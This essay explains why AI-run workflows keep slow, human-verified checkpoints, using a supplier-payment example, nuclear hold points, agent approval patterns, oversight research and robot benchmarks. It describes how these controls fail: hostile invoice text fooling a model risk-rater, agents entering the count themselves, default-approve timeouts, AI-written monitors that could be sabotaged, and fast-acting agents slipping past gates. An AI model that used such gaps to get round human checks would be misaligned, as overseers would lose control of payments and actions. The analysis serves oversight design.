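# Keeping slow, human-verified steps as control points in AI-run workflows

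## What a human checkpoint in an automated workflow is

A human checkpoint is a step in an automated process where work stops until a person acts. The person might inspect a weld, count boxes, sign a form or press a button. Builders and nuclear engineers have used such steps for decades. They matter more now because AI systems carry out long stretches of office work, and the steps that still wait for a person are often the slowest.

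An agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as running commands, sending messages or making payments. The model cannot take these actions by itself. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model operating inside a "harness", the software that determines what the model can reach, how it may act and when it has to stop. A pause for human approval is normally part of the harness. A developer could instead write "ask before paying" in the model's instructions, but the pause would then depend on the model complying. A harness with the pause built in keeps the payment tool locked until an approval arrives.

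A workflow is a sequence of steps leading to an outcome, and a checkpoint is one of those steps. (Programmers also use "checkpoint" for a saved copy of a model or of a half-finished run, which is an unrelated sense.)

### An example: paying for a delivery

A company might let AI agents do its purchasing. One agent sees that air filters are running low, compares suppliers and orders 200 filters for $6,000. The supplier ships them and sends an invoice. Another agent checks that the invoice matches the order's part number, price and quantity, then prepares the payment. The payment system holds the money until a person at the loading dock opens the cartons, counts the filters and enters the count. It releases the payment if the count is 200, but if the count is 160, it keeps holding the payment and somebody calls the supplier.

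Up to that point the agents have handled only a catalogue page, an order and an invoice. These records can all agree while the goods are short or missing, since the supplier wrote the invoice and could have copied the quantity from the order. The count is the only information in the workflow that comes from the cartons. It is a physically grounded step, meaning a person acts on or checks something in the physical world instead of relying on the agent's report.

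The dock count is also a narrow check. If an agent orders 2,000 filters by mistake and 2,000 arrive, the shipment will pass. The same agents can also spend money without a dock count if they hold a company card or can pay deposits in advance. A chokepoint is a checkpoint that every path to a given outcome must pass through. The dock count is a chokepoint for payments only if the company has closed those other routes.

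### Four properties that come apart

The dock count is slow and physical, a person does it, and it verifies something. Because these four properties occur together at the dock, it is easy to credit one of them with an effect that comes from another. Other steps in the same workflow have only some of these properties.

| Step | Slow? | Done by a person? | Physical? | Verifies something? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
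| The bank holds late payments until the next working day | Yes | No | No | No |
| A manager presses "approve" without opening the invoice | No | Yes | No | No |
| A conveyor carries cartons from the dock to the shelves | No | No | Yes | No |
| Software compares the invoice with the order | No | No | No | Yes |
| A clerk signs for an unopened pallet | No | Yes | Yes | Only that a pallet came |
| A scale weighs each carton against its expected weight | No | No | Yes | Yes |
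| A dock worker counts the filters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

People probably mistake the clerk's signature for a control more often than any other step. The clerk signs with the actual goods at hand and leaves a record that looks like evidence of a check, but the signature could be the same whatever the cartons held. The scale involves no person, but its reading depends on what is in the carton, so a company that worried only about short deliveries might reasonably prefer it to a tired human counter.

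A delay catches errors only if someone uses it to check the work. If a bank holds a bad payment overnight and nobody reviews it, the payment still goes out a day later. Involving a person guarantees little more, because people who see a great many approval prompts (on-screen requests to allow or refuse one proposed action) tend to stop reading them.

### Hold points and witness points

Engineers worked out much of the vocabulary for human checkpoints long before AI agents existed. *Quality Assurance and Quality Control in Nuclear Facilities and Activities* (2020), a handbook from the International Atomic Energy Agency, contains some of the clearest definitions. It reproduces a plant operator's template for a quality plan, which lists the activities in a job and the checks on each one. In such a plan, a hold point is an inspection, fixed in advance, beyond which work may not proceed until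 the purchaser's representative has attended or given written authorisation, whichever applies. A witness point is also an inspection fixed in advance, but work may go on without the representative if the representative received formal notice within the agreed period.

If nobody turns up to do the check, work waits at a hold point but continues at a witness point. A company can mistake a witness point for a hold point. If the payment system messages the dock when a delivery arrives, then pays after 48 hours whether or not a count has come in, the count is a witness point, even if the purchasing manual lists it as mandatory.

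The operator's template also separates the decision to stop work from the decision about how closely to check it. It has one code for a hold point and others for inspecting every item, inspecting a random sample or reviewing the paperwork. Similarly, a worker at the dock can count every carton or one in ten, and in both cases payment is held until the count is done.

The person checking must also be independent of the work. *§ 72.160 Licensee inspection*, part of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules on storing spent nuclear fuel, requires that the people who inspect an activity are not those who performed it. Where a job needs mandatory hold points, the organisation must mark them in the appropriate documents. For maintenance work, the operator in the IAEA handbook distinguishes a self-check by the person doing the job, an independent check by another qualified person, and a hold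 point that a nominated approver completes. An agent that rereads its own invoice match is performing a self-check, however carefully it rereads. The dock worker is independent of both the choice of supplier and the order, having made neither.

That operator's purchasing rules include a check much like the dock count. For important parts, engineers or an inspection agency normally check the critical features at the supplier during manufacture. Where such a visit would add nothing, the inspection on receipt must show that those features meet the requirements. The buyer writes the specification in enough detail for the receiving inspector to use it.

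Hold points slow the work, so the guidance reserves them for particular stages. A 2015 IAEA safety guide on building nuclear installations recommends choosing points at which someone can still observe or test the construction, especially before irreversible steps that matter for safety. Its examples include excavation to rock, the first concrete and the arrival of fuel on site. Nobody can inspect the rock once concrete covers it. Masterspec, which publishes construction specifications in New Zealand, likewise advises using hold points sparingly, for critical work where someone must confirm what the builders are to do or where later inspection or correction will be impossible. In purchasing, payment is often irreversible in the sense that the company cannot undo its effects at acceptable cost, because a supplier who has been dishonest about the delivery is unlikely to return the money.

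To limit delays, the 2015 guide recommends that regulators announce hold points as early as possible so that builders can plan around them. Likewise, a dock worker holds up a payment far less if their shift already matches the delivery schedule than if the company has to call them in.

### How agent software pauses for a person

Current agent software has similar stops. Zhou and colleagues describe three common patterns, which differ mainly in when the person gets involved.

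An agent that needs approval before acting stops before each potentially consequential step and asks for explicit confirmation. The purchasing agent would show a manager the supplier, the amount and the invoice, then wait for an answer before paying.

With review after an action, the agent does the work and a person inspects the result before the software commits it or moves on. This suits any work that can stay in draft. For example, an agent might prepare forty payments overnight for a manager to check in the morning before they go to the bank. If the money has already left, the manager can still find a mistake but may not be able to get the money back.

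Escalation lets the agent run on its own until the software detects a warning sign. Zhou and colleagues give sensitive data, irreversible operations and low confidence as examples. A purchasing agent could pay routine invoices on its own and stop whenever a supplier's bank details have changed since the last order.

Escalation takes the least human time of the three, but it relies most on the software, because no one sees a warning sign that the software misses. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, addresses this weakness in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*. If a language model rates the risk of a request after reading the same untrusted material as the agent, such as an invoice, hostile text in that material could cause it to mark the request as low-risk. AWS therefore recommends using fixed rules to decide which actions need a person, with a model's rating as at most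 an additional input that the rules check again. As a baseline, it recommends letting agents read data freely, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes, and setting stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

AWS also allows for standing approvals, where a reviewer approves a pattern of action once and later actions that fit it go through without review. For example, "Pay this supplier up to $500 without a count" might be a sensible standing approval. AWS advises against approvals with no limits on supplier or amount, which remove the checkpoint for a whole class of payments.

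Pausing a workflow for human approval is technically easy. Cloudflare, which hosts agents, includes a sample workflow for paying expenses in its documentation, *Human-in-the-loop patterns*. The software checks that the amount is greater than zero, reports that it is awaiting approval, and pauses. It can stay paused for months without keeping the agent running. When a person approves, the workflow processes the expense. A variant for sensitive operations requires several approvers and counts each user only once.

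Of the four properties, this sample has a person and possibly a long wait. It has nothing physical, and it verifies little unless the approver looks beyond the approval screen, which shows only an amount, a description, the requester's name and two buttons. The same pause could serve the loading dock if the developer tied its release to the count instead of a manager's button and made sure that an agent could not enter the count. Preventing that depends more on access and approval devices than on waiting.

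Developers also have to decide what happens when no reviewer responds. Cloudflare's sample workflow waits seven days, then ends in an error and leaves the expense unpaid. A companion sample sends a reminder after four hours and passes the request to a manager after 24. AWS recommends a safe fallback, which typically means blocking the operation. Blocking and escalation both preserve a hold point, but a small code change that makes the timeout approve by default turns it into a witness point.

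### Slow by nature and slow on purpose

The company has a rule that the first payment to any new supplier must wait 24 hours, although the software could make it in a second. Counting 200 filters also takes time, but nobody at the company chose that delay. It happens because someone has to open the cartons.

Researchers who study deliberate delays often call them friction. MIT Sloan's *What is beneficial friction?* defines beneficial friction as "cognitive and procedural speed bumps intentionally added to workflows", meant to make the use of generative AI more responsible and successful. The page draws on Renée Richardson Gosline, a research scientist at the school, who says people fixate on AI-generated content even when they know it may contain errors. *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) similarly treats deliberate delays as a way to increase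 reflection and prevent automatic or biased behaviour.

Friction in this sense affects how the person thinks, while a hold point is meant to keep the work in a state that someone can still inspect. Locking the manager's "approve" button for thirty seconds would be friction. It might well produce a better decision, but the manager would learn nothing more about the cartons during the wait.

Many checkpoints combine natural and chosen slowness. The count naturally takes time, but the company chose to make payment wait for it, since it could pay on the invoice and count afterwards. The company has designed an order of events in which a fast step has to wait for a slow one.

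New technology can remove a natural delay, but a delay set by a rule lasts until somebody deletes the rule. If a camera counted the filters as a robot unpacked them, the physical goods would still be checked, but without the delay or the person. The 24-hour rule would still apply. Natural delays can also give people time for useful checks that nobody assigned. Suppose an accountant habitually checked new suppliers' bank details while waiting for the dock count. No rule requires that check, and it would probably stop within a week of the camera being installed.

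## Reasons for and against keeping a slow human step

Once a camera can count filters as reliably as a dock worker, whether the company should keep the worker's step depends on why it wanted the step. Some reasons require only a delay, others require a check of the cartons, and at least one requires a person, however good the camera is.

### Time to notice and stop an error

Agents can prepare and send a payment faster than a person can read the invoice. Some of their mistakes are obvious to anyone who looks, but the company often cannot recover the money once it is sent. A delay gives someone time to catch the mistake first, so a company should delay payments that it could not recover.

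The argument assumes that the person can make use of the time. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions for this. The person needs causal power, which is an action that changes the outcome, and epistemic access, which is enough knowledge to recognise the risk and choose that action. They also need self-control, which includes the ability to stay attentive, and fitting intentions, which means they want to reduce the risk. A dock worker meets all four if reporting a short count puts the payment on hold, the cartons are open, no driver is hurrying the count and the worker has no private deal with the supplier.

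A person can have the right controls but no time to use them. In 2018 Elaine Herzberg became the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. According to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes when it alerted its operator, 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator was like an inspector at a witness point rather than a hold point, because the car kept moving whether or not the operator responded.

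Extra time is of little use if the information is wrong. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Staff uncovered the reactor core themselves, partly because their instruments showed an open valve as closed. No instrument showed whether water covered the core. A manager who spends 24 hours reviewing an invoice is in a similar position if the supplier made up the quantity. The argument from time is therefore a much better reason for the dock count than for a waiting period, and it would be about as good a reason for a reliable camera.

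### The power to refuse

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has made a different argument for human approval, which applies even if AI systems mostly do what their developers intend. Schulman (2023), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a short talk, presented it as a preliminary and "deeply flawed" idea. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. AI will come to outperform people at basically all jobs.
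2. Companies run by AI will then operate much faster than companies run by people, and AI workers will be easier to manage because they do not need the same motivation or pay.
3. Companies will therefore have strong economic reasons to hand over decisions, and militaries and governments might too.
4. People can stay in control of such institutions if important decisions still require their consent.

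Schulman proposes a "leash", a limit on autonomy that the AI system enforces on itself. Before any consequential action, such as a large transaction or firing someone, the system would have to ask a person. That person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its pros and cons, not just press "Okay", so the system might need to teach them the background and even quiz them. Schulman thought developers could start at once, since an assistant that asks before spending money or sharing passwords also gives some protection against phishing.

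This argument holds even if people are bad at catching errors. A dock worker who counts less accurately than a camera could still stop a payment to a supplier who had threatened the staff, which no camera would do unprompted. But the refusal has to change the outcome. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. If the payment system sends a refused payment to other approvers until somebody accepts it, the first person has only a pseudo-option.

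A limit that the model enforces on itself has the same weakness as an instruction to "ask before paying", so a company would do better to build the limit into the payment system. Schulman was thinking about whole institutions, where such limits would have to cover far more than payments.

The fourth premise is the least secure, because one person's power to refuse is not the same as people in general having control. When a hundred employees run a purchasing department, a manager who wants to do something improper needs several of them to cooperate. If AI agents replace everyone except one approver, the manager has to persuade or replace only that person. Keeping one approver preserves some power to refuse, but much less than the hundred employees had.

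Schulman raised two objections himself. People would press to remove the approvals because they slow things down, and regulators would face pressure to stop AI from doing work it ought to do. He considered the second more serious and compared it with New York's subway, which he said still has conductors because their union lobbied for them.

Later legislation makes his concern about regulators look reasonable. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* describes a wave of US bills with human-in-the-loop provisions, which unions regard as vital protection against job losses. One of these bills became law in Washington state and requires a physician to review certain algorithmic decisions. A physician's review can protect both a job and a patient, so a rule can be useful even if a union has an interest in it. But because of that interest, a company or legislature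 should ask whether it would still want the step if no job depended on it.

### Keeping oversight from falling behind

A third argument concerns the volume of work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when AI systems do more of the research that produces new AI systems. It defines oversight as understanding a process and exercising informed control over it. The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets.

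Automation can widen the gap between how much work needs review and how much people can review. Agents produce more code, experiments and decisions per hour than people do, and they may make more errors. Meanwhile, the company may employ fewer people who could review this work, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes. A checkpoint limits the gap for one kind of outcome, because nothing of that kind goes ahead until someone has reviewed it.

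Suppose the purchasing agents increase deliveries from 50 a week to 500, but the dock workers can count only 100. If the company pays when it receives an invoice, it pays for 400 uncounted deliveries a week and may not notice for months. If it has to count each delivery before paying, the backlog of unpaid deliveries grows by 400 a week. Suppliers complain, and the company has to hire more counters, order less or change the rule.

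Automation could also narrow the gap, which makes one premise uncertain. Chan and colleagues note that agents leave extensive logs, that companies can monitor them continuously, which people would not accept for themselves, and that AI tools might review work better or more cheaply than people. Agents could also free staff to review more, although a company might use that time to produce more instead.

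*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives reasons to expect the worse outcome. Google DeepMind's safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, assumed that AI systems working inside the company would face oversight at least as strong as its employees do. The reviewers said DeepMind had asserted this without demonstrating it. They thought review capacity was unlikely to grow with the volume of AI output, and expected people to scrutinise AI less as they came to trust it.

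A checkpoint cannot ensure that people check carefully. If 400 payments are waiting, dock workers can clear the queue by glancing at each pallet and entering the number on the invoice. The records would then show a count for every payment, even though real oversight had shrunk. Chan and colleagues propose measuring the share of AI outputs that turn out to have defects, broken down by how closely people had reviewed them. This measure would reveal the problem.

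Another limit of a slow human step is that it maintains only the skills it uses. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out that people stay competent to oversee AI through practice, and that AI now does the work that gave them that practice. A daily count keeps the dock staff good at counting, but it doesn't keep the buyer familiar with the fair price of an air filter, so the company may gradually lose the ability to question an order even while the dock count works perfectly.

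### Putting "physics in the loop"

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, makes the most formal case for slow steps. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), he argues that an AI system's effect on the world depends less on how clever it is than on what it knows and can do. He recommends designs that "put physics in the loop", so that important digital actions must pass through something slower than software.

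His model gives an agent scores between 0 and 1 for intelligence (I), knowledge (K) and control (C), where control means the actions the agent is able and permitted to take. Its competence is then

IKC + KC + C.

The first term covers discoveries that need intelligence, the second covers known procedures, and the third covers the effects of raw access. An agent with I = 0.9, K = 0.8 and C = 0.5 scores 0.36 + 0.40 + 0.50 = 1.26. Reducing its intelligence to zero lowers the score to 0.90, while halving its control lowers it to 0.63.

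Control has the stronger effect in the formula because C appears in every term. Luuk chose the formula to fit the assumption that control matters more, so it adds no independent evidence for that assumption. Luuk describes the formula as an accounting device, not a calibrated law. The assumption is reasonable for purchasing, where a highly capable agent that cannot release money is less dangerous than a mediocre one that can.

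#### The stress test

Luuk then uses a simulation to test a claim about a "fast takeoff", in which a superintelligent system gains decisive power within minutes or weeks. In his account, such a system would need to have enough knowledge or get it quickly, turn it into control quickly, and then misuse that control. Checkpoints are meant to slow the move from knowledge to control.

A simulated agent searches for useful hypotheses among a large number of useless ones, and some hypotheses become available only after it has confirmed others. The agent's intelligence, β, is the probability that it picks the best available hypothesis instead of a random one. If a fraction r of the available hypotheses is useful, its chance of picking a useful one is β + (1 − β)r. An agent with β = 0.9 is therefore at most about nine times as fast as one with β = 0.1 when useful hypotheses are very rare, and no faster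 when all the available hypotheses are useful.

Each test takes 1 unit of time in the digital setting and 100 in the physical one. In some runs, Luuk added ten chokepoints at the hypotheses that most others depend on. A test at a chokepoint takes 20 times as long in the digital setting and five times as long in the physical one. He ran agents at five levels of intelligence through six scenarios, 100 times each. The figures below are the average times an agent took to make every gain available to it.

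| Setting and agent | No chokepoints | Ten chokepoints | Slowdown | Time added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, regular (β = 0.1) | 90.3 | 146 | 1.6 times | about 56 |
| Digital, superintelligent (β = 0.9) | 10.5 | 51.5 | 4.9 times | 41 |
| Physical, regular | 8,753 | 10,093 | 1.2 times | 1,340 |
| Physical, superintelligent | 979 | 1,846 | 1.9 times | 867 |

Luuk concludes that mandatory authorization delays slow the most intelligent agents disproportionately. This is true in proportional terms, because a regular agent already wastes a lot of time on useless tests and the superintelligent agent wastes almost none. Luuk adds that the superintelligent agent leaves the time-consuming steps until the end. In the digital setting, its lead over the regular agent falls from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

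The result is weaker in absolute terms, because the superintelligent agent loses less time than the regular one in both settings and still finishes first. For someone trying to intervene, the useful figure is probably the rise from 10.5 to 51.5 units, which gives people almost five times as long to react. Whether that is enough depends on how long a unit lasts and whether anybody is watching.

The simulation also leaves out most of what happens at a loading dock. Its chokepoints impose a delay, but nobody inspects anything or refuses permission, and no agent finds a way around them. The closest equivalent in the purchasing example is the 24-hour wait for new suppliers. The results are evidence that a delay narrows a fast agent's advantage, but the simulation does not test how well a person would use the delay. Luuk notes that it is not an empirical model of deployed systems and does not represent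 competitive races, and he calls for tests on real agents.

#### Settings with no physical gate

The physical setting is slow even without chokepoints because every experiment takes time, but digital work has no such built-in delay. Luuk accepts that his proposed controls cannot stop an agent that gets past them before anyone can respond and then acts at once. He considers this typical of purely digital settings without an independent physical gate, such as financial transfers at machine speed and changes to cloud systems by anyone holding the right credentials. His examples of "physics in the loop" are physical keys and rules that require several people to authorise an action.

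Paying a supplier is a financial transfer, so the purchasing workflow would fall under this exception if the company paid on the invoice alone. Tying payment to the dock count adds the missing control point, as long as agents cannot enter the count.

A sceptic can reply that every complex system has some flaw, and that a capable enough agent will find it. Luuk grants that control-based safety would be futile if this were true. He answers that the agent must still find the flaw, get the access needed to exploit it and act before anyone responds, and that whether it can do each of these depends on the particular system. That seems right, but it gives a company no general assurance, so the company has to find out whether its own human step would stop such an agent.

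### Competitors without the step

The main economic objection is that companies that keep a slow human step will lose business to rivals that don't. A company that counts deliveries before paying for them employs more people and pays its suppliers later than a rival that pays when the invoice arrives. If customers care mostly about price and speed, the rival grows, and the first company must stop counting or shrink. Voluntary checkpoints would then disappear even if they were useful.

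Supporters of human steps mostly concede that the pressure against them exists. Schulman expected it, and Luuk writes of an incentive to erode approval gates that cause delays. The pressure can arise even without competitors. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* describes how its writer grew annoyed at approving each command from Claude Code, a coding agent, and began giving it blanket permission for many common ones.

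OpenAI's leaders have described both a wish to keep people involved and pressure against doing so. Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit*, a statement published on 8 June, "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want." They added that full automation would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that a key long-term role for people would be "deciding what is worth doing".

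Yet the first of OpenAI's three goals in the same statement is to build an automated AI researcher. Altman and Pachocki believed that AI systems might do a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028, "in tandem with our own researchers". This is compatible with rejecting full automation, but the statement doesn't commit the company to any particular step at which a person's refusal would stop the work. It also describes the incentives of commercial and national competition as "hard to escape".

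The objection is weaker than it looks where a company bears the cost of its own mistakes. If short deliveries cost more than counting the goods, a rival that pays the invoice without counting is at a disadvantage. The objection is much stronger where the harm falls on outsiders, because the careful company pays for a benefit its customers never see. Rare disasters are also a problem, because a rival could skip a check for ten years before its first large loss, and the careful company may have closed by then.

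In those cases a rule that binds every competitor works better than one company's restraint. Altman and Pachocki favour an international organisation that could coordinate leading AI developers, including by slowing frontier development when needed. Under a common rule, companies don't fall behind competitors for being careful, but Schulman's concern applies again: regulators would protect steps that mainly preserve jobs.

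### False assurance and misplaced blame

A weak checkpoint may be worse than none. Suppose a company lets AI agents pay for large orders because a clerk signs for every pallet, but the clerk never opens the pallets. Without that signature, the managers would have insisted on a count or kept the agents away from large orders. The signature has therefore led the company to take more risk, and the clerk can be blamed when a payment goes wrong.

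Policy researcher Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies and identifies two flaws. The first is that people are unable to do the oversight the policies ask for. The second, which follows from the first, is that the policies create a false sense of security about flawed algorithms and shift responsibility for harm onto front-line staff. Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Agencies would have to show evidence that people can oversee a system before making that oversight a safeguard.

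Other research supports much of the first point. Sterz and colleagues describe automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for information oneself. They also note that critics see an irony in having human experts supervise AI systems, which developers often build to outperform those same experts.

Accidents elsewhere show how the person closest to a failure can get the blame. Crootof and colleagues discuss the two Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing at first blamed the pilots. Investigators later found a design flaw in the automated flight-control system. Regulators found that Boeing had misled them about it, which left the pilots' training materials without adequate information. In the 2017 collision of the USS John McCain, which killed ten sailors, the captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode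 without knowing that this removed several safeguards.

Sterz and colleagues give the best reply to Green. They accept that the evidence on human oversight is mixed, but cite cases in which operators caught errors by automated systems, and research on what helps operators do this. In one approach, software produces a set of possible answers that very probably contains the right one. If the set has only one answer, the software proceeds without a person. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On certain tasks, this made the joint decisions of people and software more accurate.

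Their four conditions also let a company predict which checkpoints will fail. The clerk who signs for an unopened pallet has no epistemic access, so nobody should expect the signature to catch a short delivery. Sterz and colleagues also argue that three of the conditions, causal power, epistemic access and self-control, are together enough to make a person morally responsible. If a company withholds one of these, its check is useless and it has a poor case for blaming the person who signed.

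This reply describes what effective oversight would require, but it does not refute Green's complaint that policies assume effectiveness without evidence. The two positions are close in practice, since both would have a company show that a check works before relying on it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that came out of a 2025 research seminar, likewise treats ways of evaluating oversight as part of the task. It also covers risks that human intervention introduces, which at the dock would include a miscount that holds up a correct payment.

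Green's critique applies most strongly when a person has to second-guess an algorithm's judgement using the same information the algorithm had, as a manager does with an approval prompt. The dock worker has the easier task of supplying a fact that the agents do not have. Even so, a screen that displays "expected: 200" makes it easy for the worker to enter 200 without counting.

### Automating the check itself

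A company with a long queue at a human checkpoint can hand the checking to software instead of hiring more people or abandoning the check. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (Hua, 2026) uses the term "verification bottleneck" for the stage at which AI has made producing work so easy that evaluating it becomes the main constraint. The better a checkpoint is at holding back unchecked work, the longer its queue grows and the more a company gains by automating it. On this argument, a human checkpoint under heavy load is only temporary.

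This prediction is plausible, especially for checks that consist of reading documents. Whether it is a good objection to keeping the human step depends on what replaces the person. A scale that weighs each carton would clear the queue and still check the goods, while a second model that rereads the invoice would clear it just as quickly without checking the cartons.

Automated checks can also lose their independence gradually. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes the risk of a circular dependence, in which AI systems help write the monitors, evaluators and logs that later oversee AI. Errors or sabotage in that code could then disable the oversight. The dock would have a small version of this problem if the purchasing agents also maintained the software that reads the scale.

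An independent and accurate scale would preserve the check on quantity, and probably improve it, but it would stop a payment only for reasons that someone had programmed in advance. If a company had kept the worker because they could refuse a payment, replacing the worker with the scale would mean giving that power to someone else and making sure that a refusal still stopped the payment.

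## Which steps resist automation, and for how long

Whether a company can rely on difficulty alone to keep the dock count with a person depends on what makes the work hard for a machine. Some steps need skilled handling of objects that vary, or know-how that nobody has written down. Others take time that no machine can shorten, come up too rarely to be worth automating, or need a person only because a rule or a customer requires one.

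Laboratories provide some of the best evidence, because AI already helps with the desk work of science while people still do most of the work at the bench. For *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 scientists and technical staff who work with their hands, in fields from nuclear fusion to primate behaviour. Most used AI mainly at a computer, for programming and planning experiments, and only a few had used it at the bench or in the field. Their reasons were that the consequences of mistakes would be too serious, that AI tools were awkward to use where they worked, and that they doubted AI could match their tacit knowledge, meaning skill that is hard to put into words.

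The scientists interviewed were mostly thinking of chatbots such as ChatGPT, not robots. The sample was small and young, and Hou and colleagues suspect it was more open to AI than scientists in general. The interviews are therefore good evidence of why scientists keep certain steps for themselves, but weak evidence of what a machine could do. The second reason, for instance, largely concerns phones and laptops, which some laboratories ban because they carry contamination or disturb the electrodes. Equipment built into the room might avoid both problems.

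### Handling objects that vary

Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can't Do Science* (2026) describes brain surgery on mice, which Grace Chahyadinata, a graduate student at Harvard, has performed hundreds of times. She fits the head of an anaesthetised mouse into a metal frame and finds her target from landmarks on the skull. Because the landmarks differ from mouse to mouse and an error of a few millimetres ruins the experiment, a machine that repeats a fixed sequence of movements cannot do the surgery.

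Roboticists have often blamed robots' difficulty with manual work on their lack of touch. Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that a human hand has about 15,000 sensors. The magazine lists seven major robot models up to 2024, none of which took input from touch. If touch were the obstacle, manual work would stay with people until someone invented a good artificial substitute for it.

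Tests set by the roboticist Benjie Holson have weakened that explanation. Holson picked tasks he thought existing methods could not manage, such as spreading peanut butter, turning a key in a lock and turning a sock inside out, and expected some of them to take a year or more. The start-up Physical Intelligence completed them in three months, using ordinary cameras and simple pincer grippers. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do by vision alone. In the method he described, a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times and a model learns from the recordings. To automate many handling tasks, then, a company may need to pay for recorded demonstrations rather than wait for an invention.

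Robot hands with fingers are still less reliable than grippers. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives success rates of 36% for screwing in a light bulb with a fingered hand and 92% for unscrewing one. With grippers, the same model's success rates were 74% for general picking and placing and 90% for precise insertion. Its successor, Gemini Robotics 2.5, improved unevenly. According to the Chinese technology site 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), success at closing a toolbox lid rose from 0 to 93%, but brushing rubbish into a dustpan reached only 52%.

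### The robot tests of November 2026

Google DeepMind announced the model Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November (Parada, 2026). It had been used on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the news site 凤凰网, reports that a humanoid robot there picked metal brackets out of loose bins in the order the line needed them and put each into the matching container. It succeeded 96% of the time.

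This is strong evidence that a humanoid robot can do a useful sorting job in a working factory. It is much less clear how dependable the robot would be over a year, because Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, how long they took or how fast the line was running. If the robot succeeded in 96% of 25 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 80%, whereas the same result over 1,000 attempts would mean the true rate is probably between 95% and 97%.

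Even an exact 96% success rate would have different consequences in different jobs. A robot making 500 deliveries a week would fail about 20 times. Somebody would pick up a dropped carton, but a miscount, such as reporting 200 filters when there were 160, would go unnoticed.

A second test, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model had five practice runs per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then scored on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first and fully succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored runs.

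Results varied widely between tasks. Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor, which account for 30 of its 61 successes. Nearly every model failed to load a dishwasher, with five dishes ending up in the rack in 90 runs, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. The test shows that a general model can learn some physical tasks after very little practice. Because it was run in simulation, it doesn't show how the same model would handle real friction, soft materials and odd lighting. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* gives these as reasons why tasks that are easy in a simulator fail outside it. None of the ten tasks involved opening a carton and counting its contents.

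Such results also depend on how the model controls the robot. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller trained for the purpose. A low score may therefore reflect a poor connection between model and robot, which an engineer could fix without waiting for a better model.

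On real robots, the hardest tasks are still slow and expensive. Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, reports in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) that the best language model finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks on one real-robot benchmark. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in model use, which is too expensive to replace a dock worker.

The pace of change is less reassuring. On five benchmarks that Playground has tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. Precision tasks showed no measurable progress in the year to August 2026, but by November the leading system's odds of success had risen 21-fold. The year of flat results was therefore weak evidence that precision work would resist automation for years.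 Playground calculates that if the pace since September lasted another year, the best system would finish about nine in ten of the hardest tasks, for about $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter.

Expert forecasts are not much help either. In 2025 Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, expected the problem of humanoid robots to be solved in "a few" years, while the roboticist Rodney Brooks expected the first profitable deployment to take more than ten. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) collects decades of predictions that robots would arrive sooner than they did, including one from 2005 that every Korean household would have a robot by 2020. Holson made the opposite mistake, expecting progress to take longer than it did. The logistics company GXO aims to bring up to 1,000 humanoids into warehouses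 over four years if trials succeed, a plan that bears directly on loading docks (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026).

### Tasks too rare to automate

Some work stays with people because it is done too rarely to justify automating it. Andrew Carroll, writing about wet labs (laboratories that handle liquids and living material), gives an example from the first year of his PhD. He needed coconut water to help plant cells regrow their walls, and processed coconut water did not work, so he bought a fresh coconut, cracked it in the lab and filtered the water himself.

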